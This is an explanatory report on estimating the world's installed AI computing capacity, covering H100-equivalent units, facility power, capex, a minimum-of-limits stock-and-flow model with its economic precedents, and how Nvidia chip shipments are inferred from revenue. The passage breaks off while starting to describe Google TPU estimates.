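# How much AI compute can be installed: chip shipments, retirement, and the limits set by chips, electricity, datacentres and capital spending

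## How AI computing capacity is counted

AI computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic the world's AI chips can perform in a given time. Most of these chips sit in large datacentres, where companies use them to train models, run experiments and serve finished models to users. Forecasters often start from this capacity when estimating how far AI can grow over the next few years. They add up the chips that manufacturers deliver, subtract those that owners switch off, and check whether there is enough electricity, building space and money to run the rest.

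AI computing capacity is hard to count because chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, the chips differ in speed by a factor of ten or more, and chips may sit unused for months after leaving the factory. Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage, and tracks datacentre construction through permits and satellite images.

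### Chips, servers and datacentres

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. Nvidia is the largest seller, and its accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips. Its H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, which began shipping in late 2022, and its B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon designs a series called Trainium. AMD and Huawei also make accelerators.

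By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia had sold about half of the units but accounted for more than 66% of the computing power, so counting chips understates Nvidia's share of computing power.

An accelerator needs a server to work, which is a computer that combines several accelerators with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and networking. A typical H100 server holds eight GPUs. Most Blackwell chips go into a larger unit, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to one breakdown that Epoch AI cites, an eight-GPU H100 server sells for about 38% more than its GPUs alone.

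Packaging can also cause errors in chip counts based on public statements. Nvidia's "GB200 superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and each B200 contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting dies. In the units that Epoch AI uses, the figure was 3 million.

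The datacentre supplies everything else, including the switches that link servers, storage, cooling, power equipment, the building and the land. Epoch AI treats a group of buildings as one AI datacentre if they are near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run hardware specialised for AI.

### Flow and stock

Shipments are the accelerators delivered to buyers in a given period, while the installed stock is the number in place and powered at a given date. The stock can grow even when shipments fall, as happened with Nvidia's Hopper chips in late 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for the H100 and the closely related H200, excluding the versions made for China, add up to about 39,000 chips in 2022, 889,000 in 2023 and 2.67 million in 2024. Buyers had therefore received about 0.93 million by the end of 2023 and 3.6 million by the end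 of 2024. In the last quarter of 2024, shipments fell from about 791,000 to 681,000 as Blackwell began to arrive, but if no chips were retired, the stock still grew by 681,000.

Total shipments include chips that buyers have received but not yet installed. Epoch AI's sales figures are meant to count chips delivered and ready for installation, whether or not they are online. The delay between delivery and operation matters a good deal when shipments are growing quickly, because the newest deliveries are then a large part of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates this with cumulative sales to the end of 2025, which were the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from delivery to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. Evidence on the true delay is thin. CoreWeave,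 a company that rents out AI computing, spoke of roughly three months' installation time in May 2025 and of "within weeks" later that year, but the delay from recorded sale to operation could be longer because chip sellers may book a sale before the final owner takes delivery.

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals either. It reasons that accelerators last several years and that sales are rising so fast that older chips make up only a small share of the total.

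### The H100-equivalent

Adding H100s to H100s is simple. The world's fleet, however, mixes dozens of models, and a total needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI computes it by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of an H100:

H100e = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

This peak is for dense 8-bit operations. "8-bit" means the chip stores each number in eight binary digits, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because, as far as it can tell, the major AI companies now use them widely for both training models and running them (inference). "Dense" means the chip performs every operation. Nvidia's data sheets normally list a figure "with sparsity", which is twice as high because it assumes the chip can skip part of the work. The H100's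 data sheet lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so its dense figure is 1.979 × 10¹⁵, or about two thousand trillion.

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower than an H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives a rate of about 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100e, so a campus with a million Trainium2 chips holds roughly 670,000 H100e.

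H100e per chip varies widely between models. The conversion rates below are H100e divided by units in Epoch AI's shipment data, which also list each chip's rated power (explained later).

| Accelerator | Designer | H100e per chip | Rated power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 400 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 700 |
| H20 (made for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 | 400 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | 225 |
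| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 380 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 500 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | 750 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 700 |

*Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis Epoch AI published in June 2026, gives the most recent worldwide total, 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026. That is close to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, which is what a one-quarter delay after sale would produce. The total in December 2026 must be much higher, since Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. All such totals are rough. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for sales run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

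### What other units would show

H100e measures chips by their specifications on paper. Real workloads reach only part of a chip's peak performance, and that share depends on factors the unit leaves out, most importantly memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100e.

Switching to 16-bit operations would have a limited effect on the totals. Most accelerators, including the H100, run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so the ratios between them would stay the same. Chips without a faster 8-bit mode would count for twice as much. Some chips' 8-bit speeds are guesses. For example, Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the Ascend 910C, and You et al. assume that it is about double the 16-bit figure.

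Counting capacity by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor, gives a different result again. Epoch AI has calculated the total by multiplying each quarter's shipments by each chip's bandwidth. For this measure, the H200 can no longer be counted as an H100, because their bandwidths differ. Nvidia's accounts combine the two, so Epoch AI had to model the shift from the H100 to the H200 using six public data points.

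The choice of unit can make a large difference to measured growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is based on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A forecast in H100e may therefore understate growth in the fleet's capacity for agentic inference. H100e is still the more practical unit for adding up chips, because peak operations are listed in nearly all chips' data sheets and do not depend on how the chips are used.

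### Rated power and facility power

Electricity figures need the same care as chip counts. An accelerator's rated power, which data sheets list as thermal design power or TDP, is roughly the most electricity that it can draw continuously. Facility power is what the whole datacentre draws, and it is about twice as high. Epoch AI builds up the difference in steps for Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks:

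- The CPUs, memory and networking inside the servers raise the draw to 1.53 times that of the GPUs.
- Switches between servers and other computing equipment multiply it by 1.14, which gives the "IT power", the electricity that reaches the computers as a whole.
- Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4.

Multiplying the three factors (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4) gives 2.44, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs about 2.4 kilowatts of facility power. One gigawatt of facility power can therefore support about 410,000 such chips, compared with the million obtained by dividing by rated power alone. For the older H100 servers, Epoch AI replaces the first two factors with a single multiplier of 1.82. With the same 1.4 allowance for cooling and losses, an H100, rated at 700 watts, needs about 1.8 kilowatts.

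The last factor is the datacentre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility power divided by the power that reaches the computers. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Engineers usually report PUE as an annual average. Google's was 1.09 across its datacentres in 2025, while a survey of large sites by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, found 1.44. Calculating how many chips a site can hold requires the peak value, which tends to be somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about a site. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the overall multiplier for the Blackwell racks falls from 2.44 to about 2.1.

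"A gigawatt of AI" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says where the power is measured. The 96 AI datacentres in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power capacity and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power capacity, a ratio of 1.3. Their average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's accelerators at more than 15 million H100e and their power draw at over 10 gigawatts. That power figure covers only the rated power of the chips, and the datacentres around them would need more than 20 gigawatts.

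Power also does not translate directly into computing capacity. The largest known AI datacentre by IT power is Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has less power (946 megawatts) but more computing capacity (1.11 million H100e), because its chips perform more operations per watt.

### Who pays and who owns

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets. For AI that means chips, servers, buildings and power equipment, not running costs such as electricity and wages. In Epoch AI's cost model, a datacentre costs $38 billion in capex per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, construction and utility works. The same datacentre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so cost figures need to specify which type of power they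 use.

Hyperscalers are the few companies that build datacentres on the largest scale. Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of AI models, mostly rent their computing from hyperscalers and other cloud companies, so the same chips can appear under Amazon in a table of owners and under Anthropic in a table of users.

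### Why forecasters want the stock

The installed stock of chips limits how much AI work can be done at once. The stock at the end of 2025, estimated at 16 million H100e, could perform at most about 3 × 10²² operations per second, or 10³⁰ in a year. Training new models, testing research ideas and answering users' questions all share this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a company with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of that for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at the same time.

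No single developer is yet close to holding all of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or roughly 10–15% of the capacity running worldwide, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. Developers can therefore grow faster than the world's stock by taking a larger share of it, but only for a limited time. If the two leaders hold 20% today and their capacity grows each year by a factor one third larger than the world's, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the stock does, so forecasts of the most capable models a few years ahead depend heavily on forecasts of the world's total stock of AI chips.

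The stock of installed chips would respond slowly to a slowdown in spending. If companies held their capex flat, yearly deliveries of new chips might stop growing, but the stock would keep rising for years because deliveries would still exceed the number of old chips retired.

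## The model: shipments, retirements, four limits and a minimum

In a stock-and-flow forecast, the forecaster first adds up the chips that exist, using shipments and retirements, and then works out how many chips the available electricity, datacentre space and money could each support. The smallest of these four figures is the estimate of the installed stock. The inputs come in chips, gigawatts and dollars, but all four figures are in H100e at the end of a year, so they can be compared.

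### The equations

The chip-limited stock is every accelerator that makers have delivered and owners have not yet retired, whether or not it has power and a place to run. In year t it is

C(t) = Σ D(s) × S(t − s), summed over every year s up to t

Here D(s) is the shipments in year s, and S is the survival curve, the share of a year's shipments still in service after a given number of years. Suppose makers shipped 2 million H100e two years ago, 5 million last year and 10 million this year, and that 98% of chips survive one year and 90% survive two. The chip-limited stock is then 1.8 + 4.9 + 10 = 16.7 million H100e.

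Subtracting one year's total from the next gives a shorter form, in which R(t) stands for the chips that owners retire during the year:

C(t) = C(t − 1) + D(t) − R(t)

The short form is easier to calculate by hand, but the forecaster has to supply a figure for retirements. The full sum calculates retirements from the chips' ages. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public dataset, breaks its estimates down by chip model and period, so a forecaster can track the age of each batch separately.

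The second equation covers electricity:

electricity limit = power available to AI datacentres ÷ facility power per H100e

The divisor is an average over the whole fleet, including old chips. An H100 needs about 1.8 kilowatts of facility power, so 19 million H100s would use 34 of the 40 gigawatts available. The remaining 6 gigawatts would run about 6 million H100e of newer chips, which need 1 kilowatt per H100e, for a total of 25 million H100e. Applying the newer chips' figure to the whole fleet would give 40 million.

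The datacentre limit has the same divisor:

datacentre limit = fitted-out capacity ÷ facility power per H100e

Fitted-out capacity is the facility power that finished buildings can distribute and cool. It is less than the available power when a utility has a line ready but builders have not finished the cooling plant, and more when a finished hall is waiting for a grid connection. The formulas for the two limits differ only in the numerator, so the limits are separate only if the forecaster has separate data for available power and fitted-out capacity.

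The electricity and datacentre limits merge easily in practice. *Supply Capacity Model* (2026) is a published projection to 2040 that lists an "automated analysis pipeline" as its author. In its first version, the two limits became one. The revised version multiplies datacentre megawatts by a "packing efficiency", which allows for problems with cooling, transformers and permits. This factor stays at 1 in three of the four scenarios and falls to 0.65 by 2040 in the other. Both limits still start from the same megawatt figure, so an error in that figure affects both.

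The last of the four limits is money:

capex limit = surviving paid-for stock + capex in the year ÷ all-in cost per H100e

A chip needs electricity for as long as it runs, but its owner pays the capital cost only once, so each year's capital spending has to cover only that year's new chips. The all-in cost is the capital cost of one H100e in service, including its share of the server, network, building and power equipment. The paid-for stock includes chips that have arrived but have nowhere to run yet.

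The installed stock is then

installed stock = min(chip-limited stock, electricity limit, datacentre limit, capex limit)

The smallest limit is the binding constraint, and relaxing it alone would raise the total. Each of the other limits has slack, which is the amount by which it exceeds the binding one. To convert the stock into computing work per year, forecasters multiply it by the H100's peak speed, the seconds in a year and a utilisation rate.

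### An invented example over two years

The quantities in this example are invented, but the two ratios, 1 kilowatt and $35,000 per H100e, are close to those of a new site. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, before cooling. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, such a site would cost about $32,000 per H100e. The scale is also realistic, since one column of AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection written to support a scenario about AI progress, shows annual production of 25 million H100e and a cumulative total of 40 million.

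Year 1 starts with 20 million H100e, all running. Makers ship 25 million and owners retire 1 million, so chips allow 44 million. AI datacentres can draw 40 gigawatts, enough for 40 million, but the finished buildings have room for only 36 gigawatts, or 36 million. Companies spend $1,050 billion, which pays for 30 million at $35,000 each. Added to the 19 million left from the start of the year, that means spending allows 49 million. Datacentre space is the tightest limit, so at the end of the year 36 million H100e are running and 8 million are waiting.

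In year 2, shipments, retirements and spending stay the same, while electricity rises to 80 gigawatts and finished space to 75. The chip-limited stock becomes 44 + 25 − 1 = 68 million. Capex allows 73 million, of which 43 million are survivors already paid for and 30 million are new. Chips are now the binding limit, and the 8 million that were waiting go into service.

| Million H100e | Year 1 | Year 2 |
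|---|---|---|
| Chip-limited stock at the start | 20 | 44 |
| Shipments | 25 | 25 |
| Retirements | 1 | 1 |
| Chip-limited stock at the end | 44 | 68 |
| Electricity limit | 40 | 80 |
| Datacentre limit | 36 | 75 |
| Capex limit | 49 | 73 |
| Installed stock | 36 | 68 |
| Chips waiting | 8 | 0 |

Each extra gigawatt of finished space in year 1, up to four, would have put another million chips to work. Beyond that, electricity would have limited the total to 40 million. An extra gigawatt of electricity or an extra million chips would have made no difference that year. The extra chips would have helped a year later, though, because they would still have been available when chips became the binding constraint.

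The installed stock can also grow at a very different rate from shipments. Makers ship 25 million chips in both years, but the installed stock rises by 16 million in the first and 32 million in the second.

The capex limit is the easiest to get wrong, because it depends on how the forecaster treats the 8 million waiting chips. Counting them as paid for is consistent with year 1 spending, since 25 million chips cost $875 billion all-in and companies spent $1,050 billion. If the forecaster instead added year 2 purchases to the installed stock alone, the limit would be 35 + 30 = 65 million rather than 73 million. Capex would then seem to bind, but only because the forecaster had charged for the waiting chips twice. If owners had bought the chips but not yet paid for the buildings, the right figure would be between 65 and 73 million.

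*Supply Capacity Model* errs in the opposite direction. It adds up yearly spending without write-downs, a simplification acknowledged in its documentation. In the example, this would give 20 + 30 + 30 = 80 million. The sum carries forward $175 billion that companies did not need in year 1 (enough for 5 million H100e) and never removes the 2 million retired chips.

The equations also leave out installation time. If chips took three months to install and arrived evenly through the year, about 6 million of those shipped in year 2 would still be uninstalled at the end of that year. The installed stock would be about 62 million, even with electricity, space and money to spare. Uninstalled chips are therefore weak evidence that power or space is the limit, unless there are more of them than normal installation delays would explain.

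### The minimum of stocks and the minimum of additions

A forecaster could also apply the minimum to what each year adds:

installed stock = surviving installed stock + min(shipments, spare electricity, spare space, chips that the year's capex can buy)

In year 1 this gives the same result as before. There are 19 million survivors. Shipments allow 25 million additions, electricity 21 million, space 17 million and capex 30 million. Space allows the fewest, so the total is 19 + 17 = 36 million.

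The results differ in year 2. Of the 36 million installed chips, 35 million survive. Electricity could support 45 million more, space 40 million and capex 30 million, but shipments are 25 million, so the total is 60 million. It is not 68 million because this version omits the 8 million chips left over from year 1. It would give 68 million if the forecaster added those chips to year 2 shipments and counted the money already spent on them.

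Which version is right depends on whether the unused part of a limit can be used in later years. A chip in a warehouse can be, at least for a year or two. If the 25 million are chips that buyers have received, the minimum of stocks is right and 60 million is an undercount. This is normally the case for past years, where the input is a record of deliveries.

Unused factory capacity cannot be saved for later. Suppose that factories could make 25 million chips in year 1, but buyers have room for only 17 million and order only that many. The factories cannot then make 33 million in year 2 to compensate, so the installed stock at the end of year 2 is 60 million, as the minimum of additions gives. This matters most for forecasts, where "shipments" often means the output that manufacturers plan or could reach. In reality, some buyers would cancel orders and others would store the chips. If half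 of the 8 million surplus chips were made and stored, the installed stock at the end of year 2 would be 64 million.

Electricity is more like factory time than like chips. If 4 gigawatts go unused in year 1, that does not raise the electricity limit by 4 gigawatts in year 2, although the power plants and lines are still there.

A third approach takes the minimum of several growth rates as the growth rate of usable supply. A teaching calculator for a Stanford course does this with default rates of 45% a year for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth, 15% for energy and 35% for the links between chips, so usable supply grows by 15% a year. The course page calls the calculator a toy, not a forecasting model, partly because it treats the factors as independent.

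A more basic problem is that growth rates don't show how far each limit is above the installed stock. From year 1 to year 2 of the example, the chip-limited stock grows by 55%, the electricity limit by 100%, the datacentre limit by 108% and the capex limit by 49%. Applying the lowest rate to the 36 million installed in year 1 gives about 54 million for year 2, with capex as the bottleneck. The correct figure is 68 million, and capex binds in neither year. The lowest growth rate is a good guide to growth in the installed stock only when all the limits start at about the same level, or when the slowest-growing limit already binds.

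### Where the equations come from

The sum over past shipments is a form of the perpetual inventory method, which economists use to estimate a country's stock of buildings and machines. It is called perpetual because it gives a continuous, up-to-date picture. Goldsmith (1951), in *A Perpetual Inventory of National Wealth*, compared five ways of measuring national wealth every year. He ruled out a full census because nobody had taken one that covered all households, businesses and public bodies, and nobody seemed likely to. Instead he added up past capital spending and subtracted depreciation.

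The method needs records going back as far as the life of the asset. To value the commercial buildings standing at the end of 1896, with an assumed life of 40 years, Goldsmith needed construction spending from 1857 onwards. He thought the figures from before 1869 were little better than guesses. But spending rose so steeply afterwards that errors in the early figures soon had little effect on the total.

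AI chips suit the method well for the same reason, and they also have much shorter lives than buildings. Epoch AI starts its Nvidia series in 2022 and expects it to cover the vast majority of existing Nvidia chips. Goldsmith also recommended periodically checking the totals against census-type data, which is harder with chips. Epoch AI compares its estimates with Nvidia's own shipment totals, but that tests how many chips were shipped, not how many are still running.

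Goldsmith measured value, whereas the chip model counts machines. *Perpetual inventory method* (Dey-Chowdhury, 2008), a guide from Britain's Office for National Statistics, distinguishes gross from net stock. The gross stock is the sum of past purchases still in service, and the net stock subtracts the value they have lost with age. In the guide's example, an owner buys assets for £200, £50 and £10 that last 50, ten and five years respectively. By year 10 the £10 asset has left service, so the gross stock is £250, while the net stock is £179. The chip-limited stock is a gross stock, in which a four-year-old H100 counts as much as a new one.

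The chip model is also simpler than the general method in the OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for national statisticians. That method adds up investment and corrects for both retirement and lost efficiency. The chip model corrects only for retirement, which is reasonable if chips keep their peak speed until they fail or leave service.

The survival curve is part of the same tradition. Dey-Chowdhury describes a "linear" pattern, in which an asset is equally likely to retire at any time between its purchase and twice its average life. With an average life of five years, the figure Britain's statisticians used for computers, a batch of 10 million chips would lose 1 million a year for ten years. Dey-Chowdhury calls retirement straight after purchase "somewhat unrealistic" and also describes a delayed pattern, in which retirements fall between 75% and 125% of the average life. The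 same batch would then lose no chips for three years and nine months, and 4 million a year after that until none were left. In a fleet where most chips are under three years old, the choice between these patterns largely determines whether there are any retirements to subtract.

Many economic models simply assume that a constant share of the stock wears out each year. This rule fits badly when the stock is growing fast. In the invented example, 1 million of the opening 20 million chips, or 5%, retire in year 1. The same rate would retire 2.2 million of the 44 million chips in year 2, although more than half of those 44 million are less than a year old.

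Dividing by power or cost per H100e and then taking the minimum is a method from the economics of production. Wassily Leontief, an economist at Harvard, built tables of what each American industry bought from every other. In *Input-Output Economics* (1951), he expressed each input as a ratio to the industry's total output, such as the steel and glass that went into $1,000 worth of cars. He considered many of these ratios "largely fixed by technology". If they are fixed, more of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another, and output is the smallest value of input ÷ requirement per unit of output across all the inputs. *Resource competition and technological diversity* writes Leontief's production function in this form.

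Leontief mostly worked in the other direction, from the output wanted to the inputs needed. In 1945 forecasters used ratios from 1939 to estimate how much steel a fully employed American economy would need in 1950. They estimated at least 98 million tons, and actual production in 1950, with the mills at full capacity, was 96.8 million. They did adjust the coal and oil figures, because railways were moving from steam to diesel. Facility power per H100e must also be adjusted over time, since newer chips do more work per watt. In AI 2027 it falls from 1.3 kilowatts to 0.55 over five yearly columns.

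Leontief's tables describe flows (what an industry buys and produces in a year), while the AI model applies the minimum to stocks. *Resource competition and technological diversity* distinguishes resources that production uses up from "funds", which production needs but which do not become part of the product. Chips and buildings are funds, and electricity is a resource that datacentres use up continuously. The AI model can put all three in one formula because it measures electricity by its rate of supply at a given date, in gigawatts.

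Other models also combine a capital stock that changes each period with a minimum rule. *Distributional effects of technological regime changes*, a simulation of competing firms, updates each firm's capital by subtracting depreciation and adding investment, then limits production to what the scarcer of capital and labour allows. The minimum rule assumes that inputs are needed in fixed proportions, which is easiest to defend over short periods. *Global supply chains amplify economic costs of future extreme heat risk* uses fixed proportions because firms hit by a heatwave cannot quickly find substitutes for missing inputs. Over several years, prices change and firms substitute between inputs, so the rule holds less well.

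In farming, the same rule is known as Liebig's law of the minimum, after the German chemist Justus von Liebig. *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham) traces it to an earlier German agronomist, Carl Sprengel. Spreading salt helped some fields and not others, and in 1828 Sprengel argued that the fields it didn't help either had enough salt already or lacked something else. A plant that needs twelve substances will not grow if one is missing, and will grow poorly if one is too scarce.

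Two statements in Liebig's 1855 version apply directly to the invented example. The first is that yields rise in proportion to the mineral nutrients a farmer supplies, much as each gigawatt of space in year 1 allows another million chips to run. The second is that adding nutrients to soil already rich in them does nothing, much like raising a limit that already has slack.

Crop trials give the rule some support. *A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response*, by Grimm, Paris and Williams, tested it on five datasets against smooth curves that other researchers had fitted. The minimum rule did better for wheat, corn and cotton, and the test was inconclusive for silage and sugar beets. These results are not evidence about datacentres, but the argument there is more direct because a chip without power does no computing.

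The farming research shows a problem with taking one minimum for the whole world. Berck and Helfand (1988), in *Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions*, assumed that the minimum rule holds for each plant, that one input (say, fertiliser) reaches every plant equally, and that another (say, water) varies across the field. More fertiliser then helps only on the land where fertiliser is the scarce input. That area shrinks as the farmer adds more, so the whole field's yield levels off smoothly instead of at a sharp corner, as it would with a single minimum. They also proved that spreading the same average amount of water less evenly can never raise the total yield and will usually lower it.

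The global minimum is an upper bound on the number of chips that can run, because different regions can have different shortages. Suppose the 44 million chips and 36 gigawatts of space from year 1 are divided between two regions, one with 26 million chips and space for 16 million, and the other with 18 million chips and space for 20 million. If chips cannot move between them, 16 + 18 = 34 million run, 2 million fewer than the global minimum of 36 million. Adding 2 gigawatts of space, split equally, would let only 1 million more chips run, because the second region already has spare space. The global minimum is closest to the true total when owners can send chips wherever there is power and space.

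## How annual shipments are estimated

Shipments, written D(s) in the model's first equation, are the input that everything else builds on, and almost no chip company publishes them. Most companies do publish revenue every quarter, so Epoch AI usually starts from the money and divides by price:

chips shipped = AI hardware revenue × the chip model's share of that revenue ÷ its average price

The accuracy of shipment estimates depends on what each company discloses. Nvidia discloses the most and is also the largest seller, so its figures account for most of the world total.

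### Nvidia, step by step

Nvidia reports revenue for its data centre division and splits it into compute (mainly GPUs, with some CPUs and complete servers) and networking (the cables and switches that connect them). Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases the estimate on compute revenue only. That revenue includes some software and cloud rental, about $2 billion out of roughly $100 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of compute revenue as hardware. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so it runs about 11 months ahead of the calendar year.

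| Nvidia fiscal period | Data centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (Feb 2022 – Jan 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 (Feb 2023 – Jan 2024) | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 (Feb 2024 – Jan 2025) | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first three quarters (Feb – Oct 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

The next step is to divide each quarter's compute revenue among chip models. Nvidia does not consistently report this split, but its executives often give figures when they discuss results. For example, they reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025, and said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data centre compute revenue in the following quarter. Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) brought in about 80% of compute revenue in 2023 and 2024. The versions made for China brought in around 15% while their export was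 legal. Epoch AI assumes zero revenue from some minor products, including the L40, a cheaper data centre GPU from 2023, so it counts any revenue from them under Hopper or another main model.

Prices are harder to pin down, because Nvidia negotiates them privately. Epoch AI collects press reports and analysts' estimates and turns them into ranges.

| Chip | Period | Assumed average price |
|---|---|---|
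| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| B200 | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

Some reported prices are for a bare GPU, and others are for a GPU's share of a complete server. Nvidia sells both, and its compute revenue includes both. One 2023 estimate attributed about 20% of Nvidia's data centre revenue to complete servers, so parts other than GPUs would make up less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI does not model the added price of these parts separately but makes its price ranges wide enough to cover it.

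Most of the evidence on Blackwell prices concerns 72-GPU racks. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put a B200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while analysts at the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of the rack price covers networking and part goes to other companies that assemble servers, so Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU is lower than these figures suggest. Epoch AI settled on $35,000–40,000 and then widened the range, an adjustment it calls "somewhat unprincipled". A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a lower price of $25,000–32,000 at a gross margin of 75–80%. Epoch AI trusts this method less because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on that chip.

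The last step converts the results from fiscal to calendar quarters, assuming that sales were even within each period. For example, dividing the $11 billion in sales from the first large Blackwell quarter by $37,000, the middle of the B200 price range, gives about 297,000 chips. Roughly five sevenths of that fiscal quarter fell in 2024, so 212,000 of the chips count toward the last quarter of 2024 and the rest toward 2025. Epoch AI lists 201,000 for that quarter. Assuming even sales probably puts too many chips in 2024, since production was still rising, but such errors are small over a full year.

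### The check against Nvidia's own count

Jensen Huang's statement in late 2025 allows a rare direct test of shipment estimates. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs, for $100 billion, and 3 million Blackwell GPUs (6 million dies) through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs for the same period. Its total of 6.84 million is only 2% below Huang's 7 million. The shortfall is about 7% in H100e, because Epoch AI's estimate includes fewer Blackwell GPUs, each of which counts as 2.5 H100e.

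The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a bug that had made the model use higher Nvidia prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper estimate above Huang's figure. The team then raised its price assumptions, which brought the cumulative total back to nearly its previous value.

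Blackwell is the better test, and Epoch AI's estimate for it is about 15% too low. The estimated 2.54 million GPUs contain about 5.1 million dies, while Huang's figure is 6 million, too large a gap for rounding to explain. Adding up the 95th-percentile figures for every quarter of B200 and B300 shipments gives 2.97 million GPUs, so Huang's figure, equivalent to 3 million GPUs, is at the very top of the range or just above it. Epoch AI's ranges therefore look too narrow, at least for Blackwell.

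The two most likely sources of the error are price and the split of revenue between generations. At Epoch AI's central prices, 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs would have brought in about $100 billion, or $39,000 each. The same revenue from 3 million GPUs would be $33,000 each, at the bottom of the B200 price range. The average could be that low if Nvidia sold more standalone B200s, or more of the weaker B100s, than the model assumes, since both cost less than the chips in 72-GPU racks.

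The other possibility is that some revenue counted as Hopper was Blackwell revenue. Epoch AI's allocation gives Hopper about $126 billion, compared with the $100 billion Huang mentioned. Moving $18 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would raise Blackwell to 3 million GPUs, cut Hopper to about 3.7 million and leave Hopper revenue at $108 billion. These figures fit Huang's round numbers fairly well, but Nvidia's quarterly comments on the split were quite specific, which counts against this explanation. Some of the excess Hopper revenue may also be L40 sales, although one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion of those for 2023.

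Another Nvidia statement suggests that the Blackwell estimate is too low. The company said that by April 2025 hyperscalers were deploying almost 1,000 of the 72-GPU racks a week. Over 13 weeks that would be up to 936,000 GPUs, while Epoch AI's estimate for the second quarter of 2025 is 651,000 Blackwell GPUs. The statement is not strong evidence, because Nvidia is a seller describing its own best weeks, but it is consistent with Huang's figure. Epoch AI has not resolved the gap.

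### Google: from a supplier's revenue to chips

Google does not sell its TPUs the way Nvidia sells GPUs, so there is no Google revenue from which to estimate shipments. Broadcom, a chip designer, turns Google's architecture into a physical design and orders production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Google then buys the chips from Broadcom, which reports its AI chip revenue.

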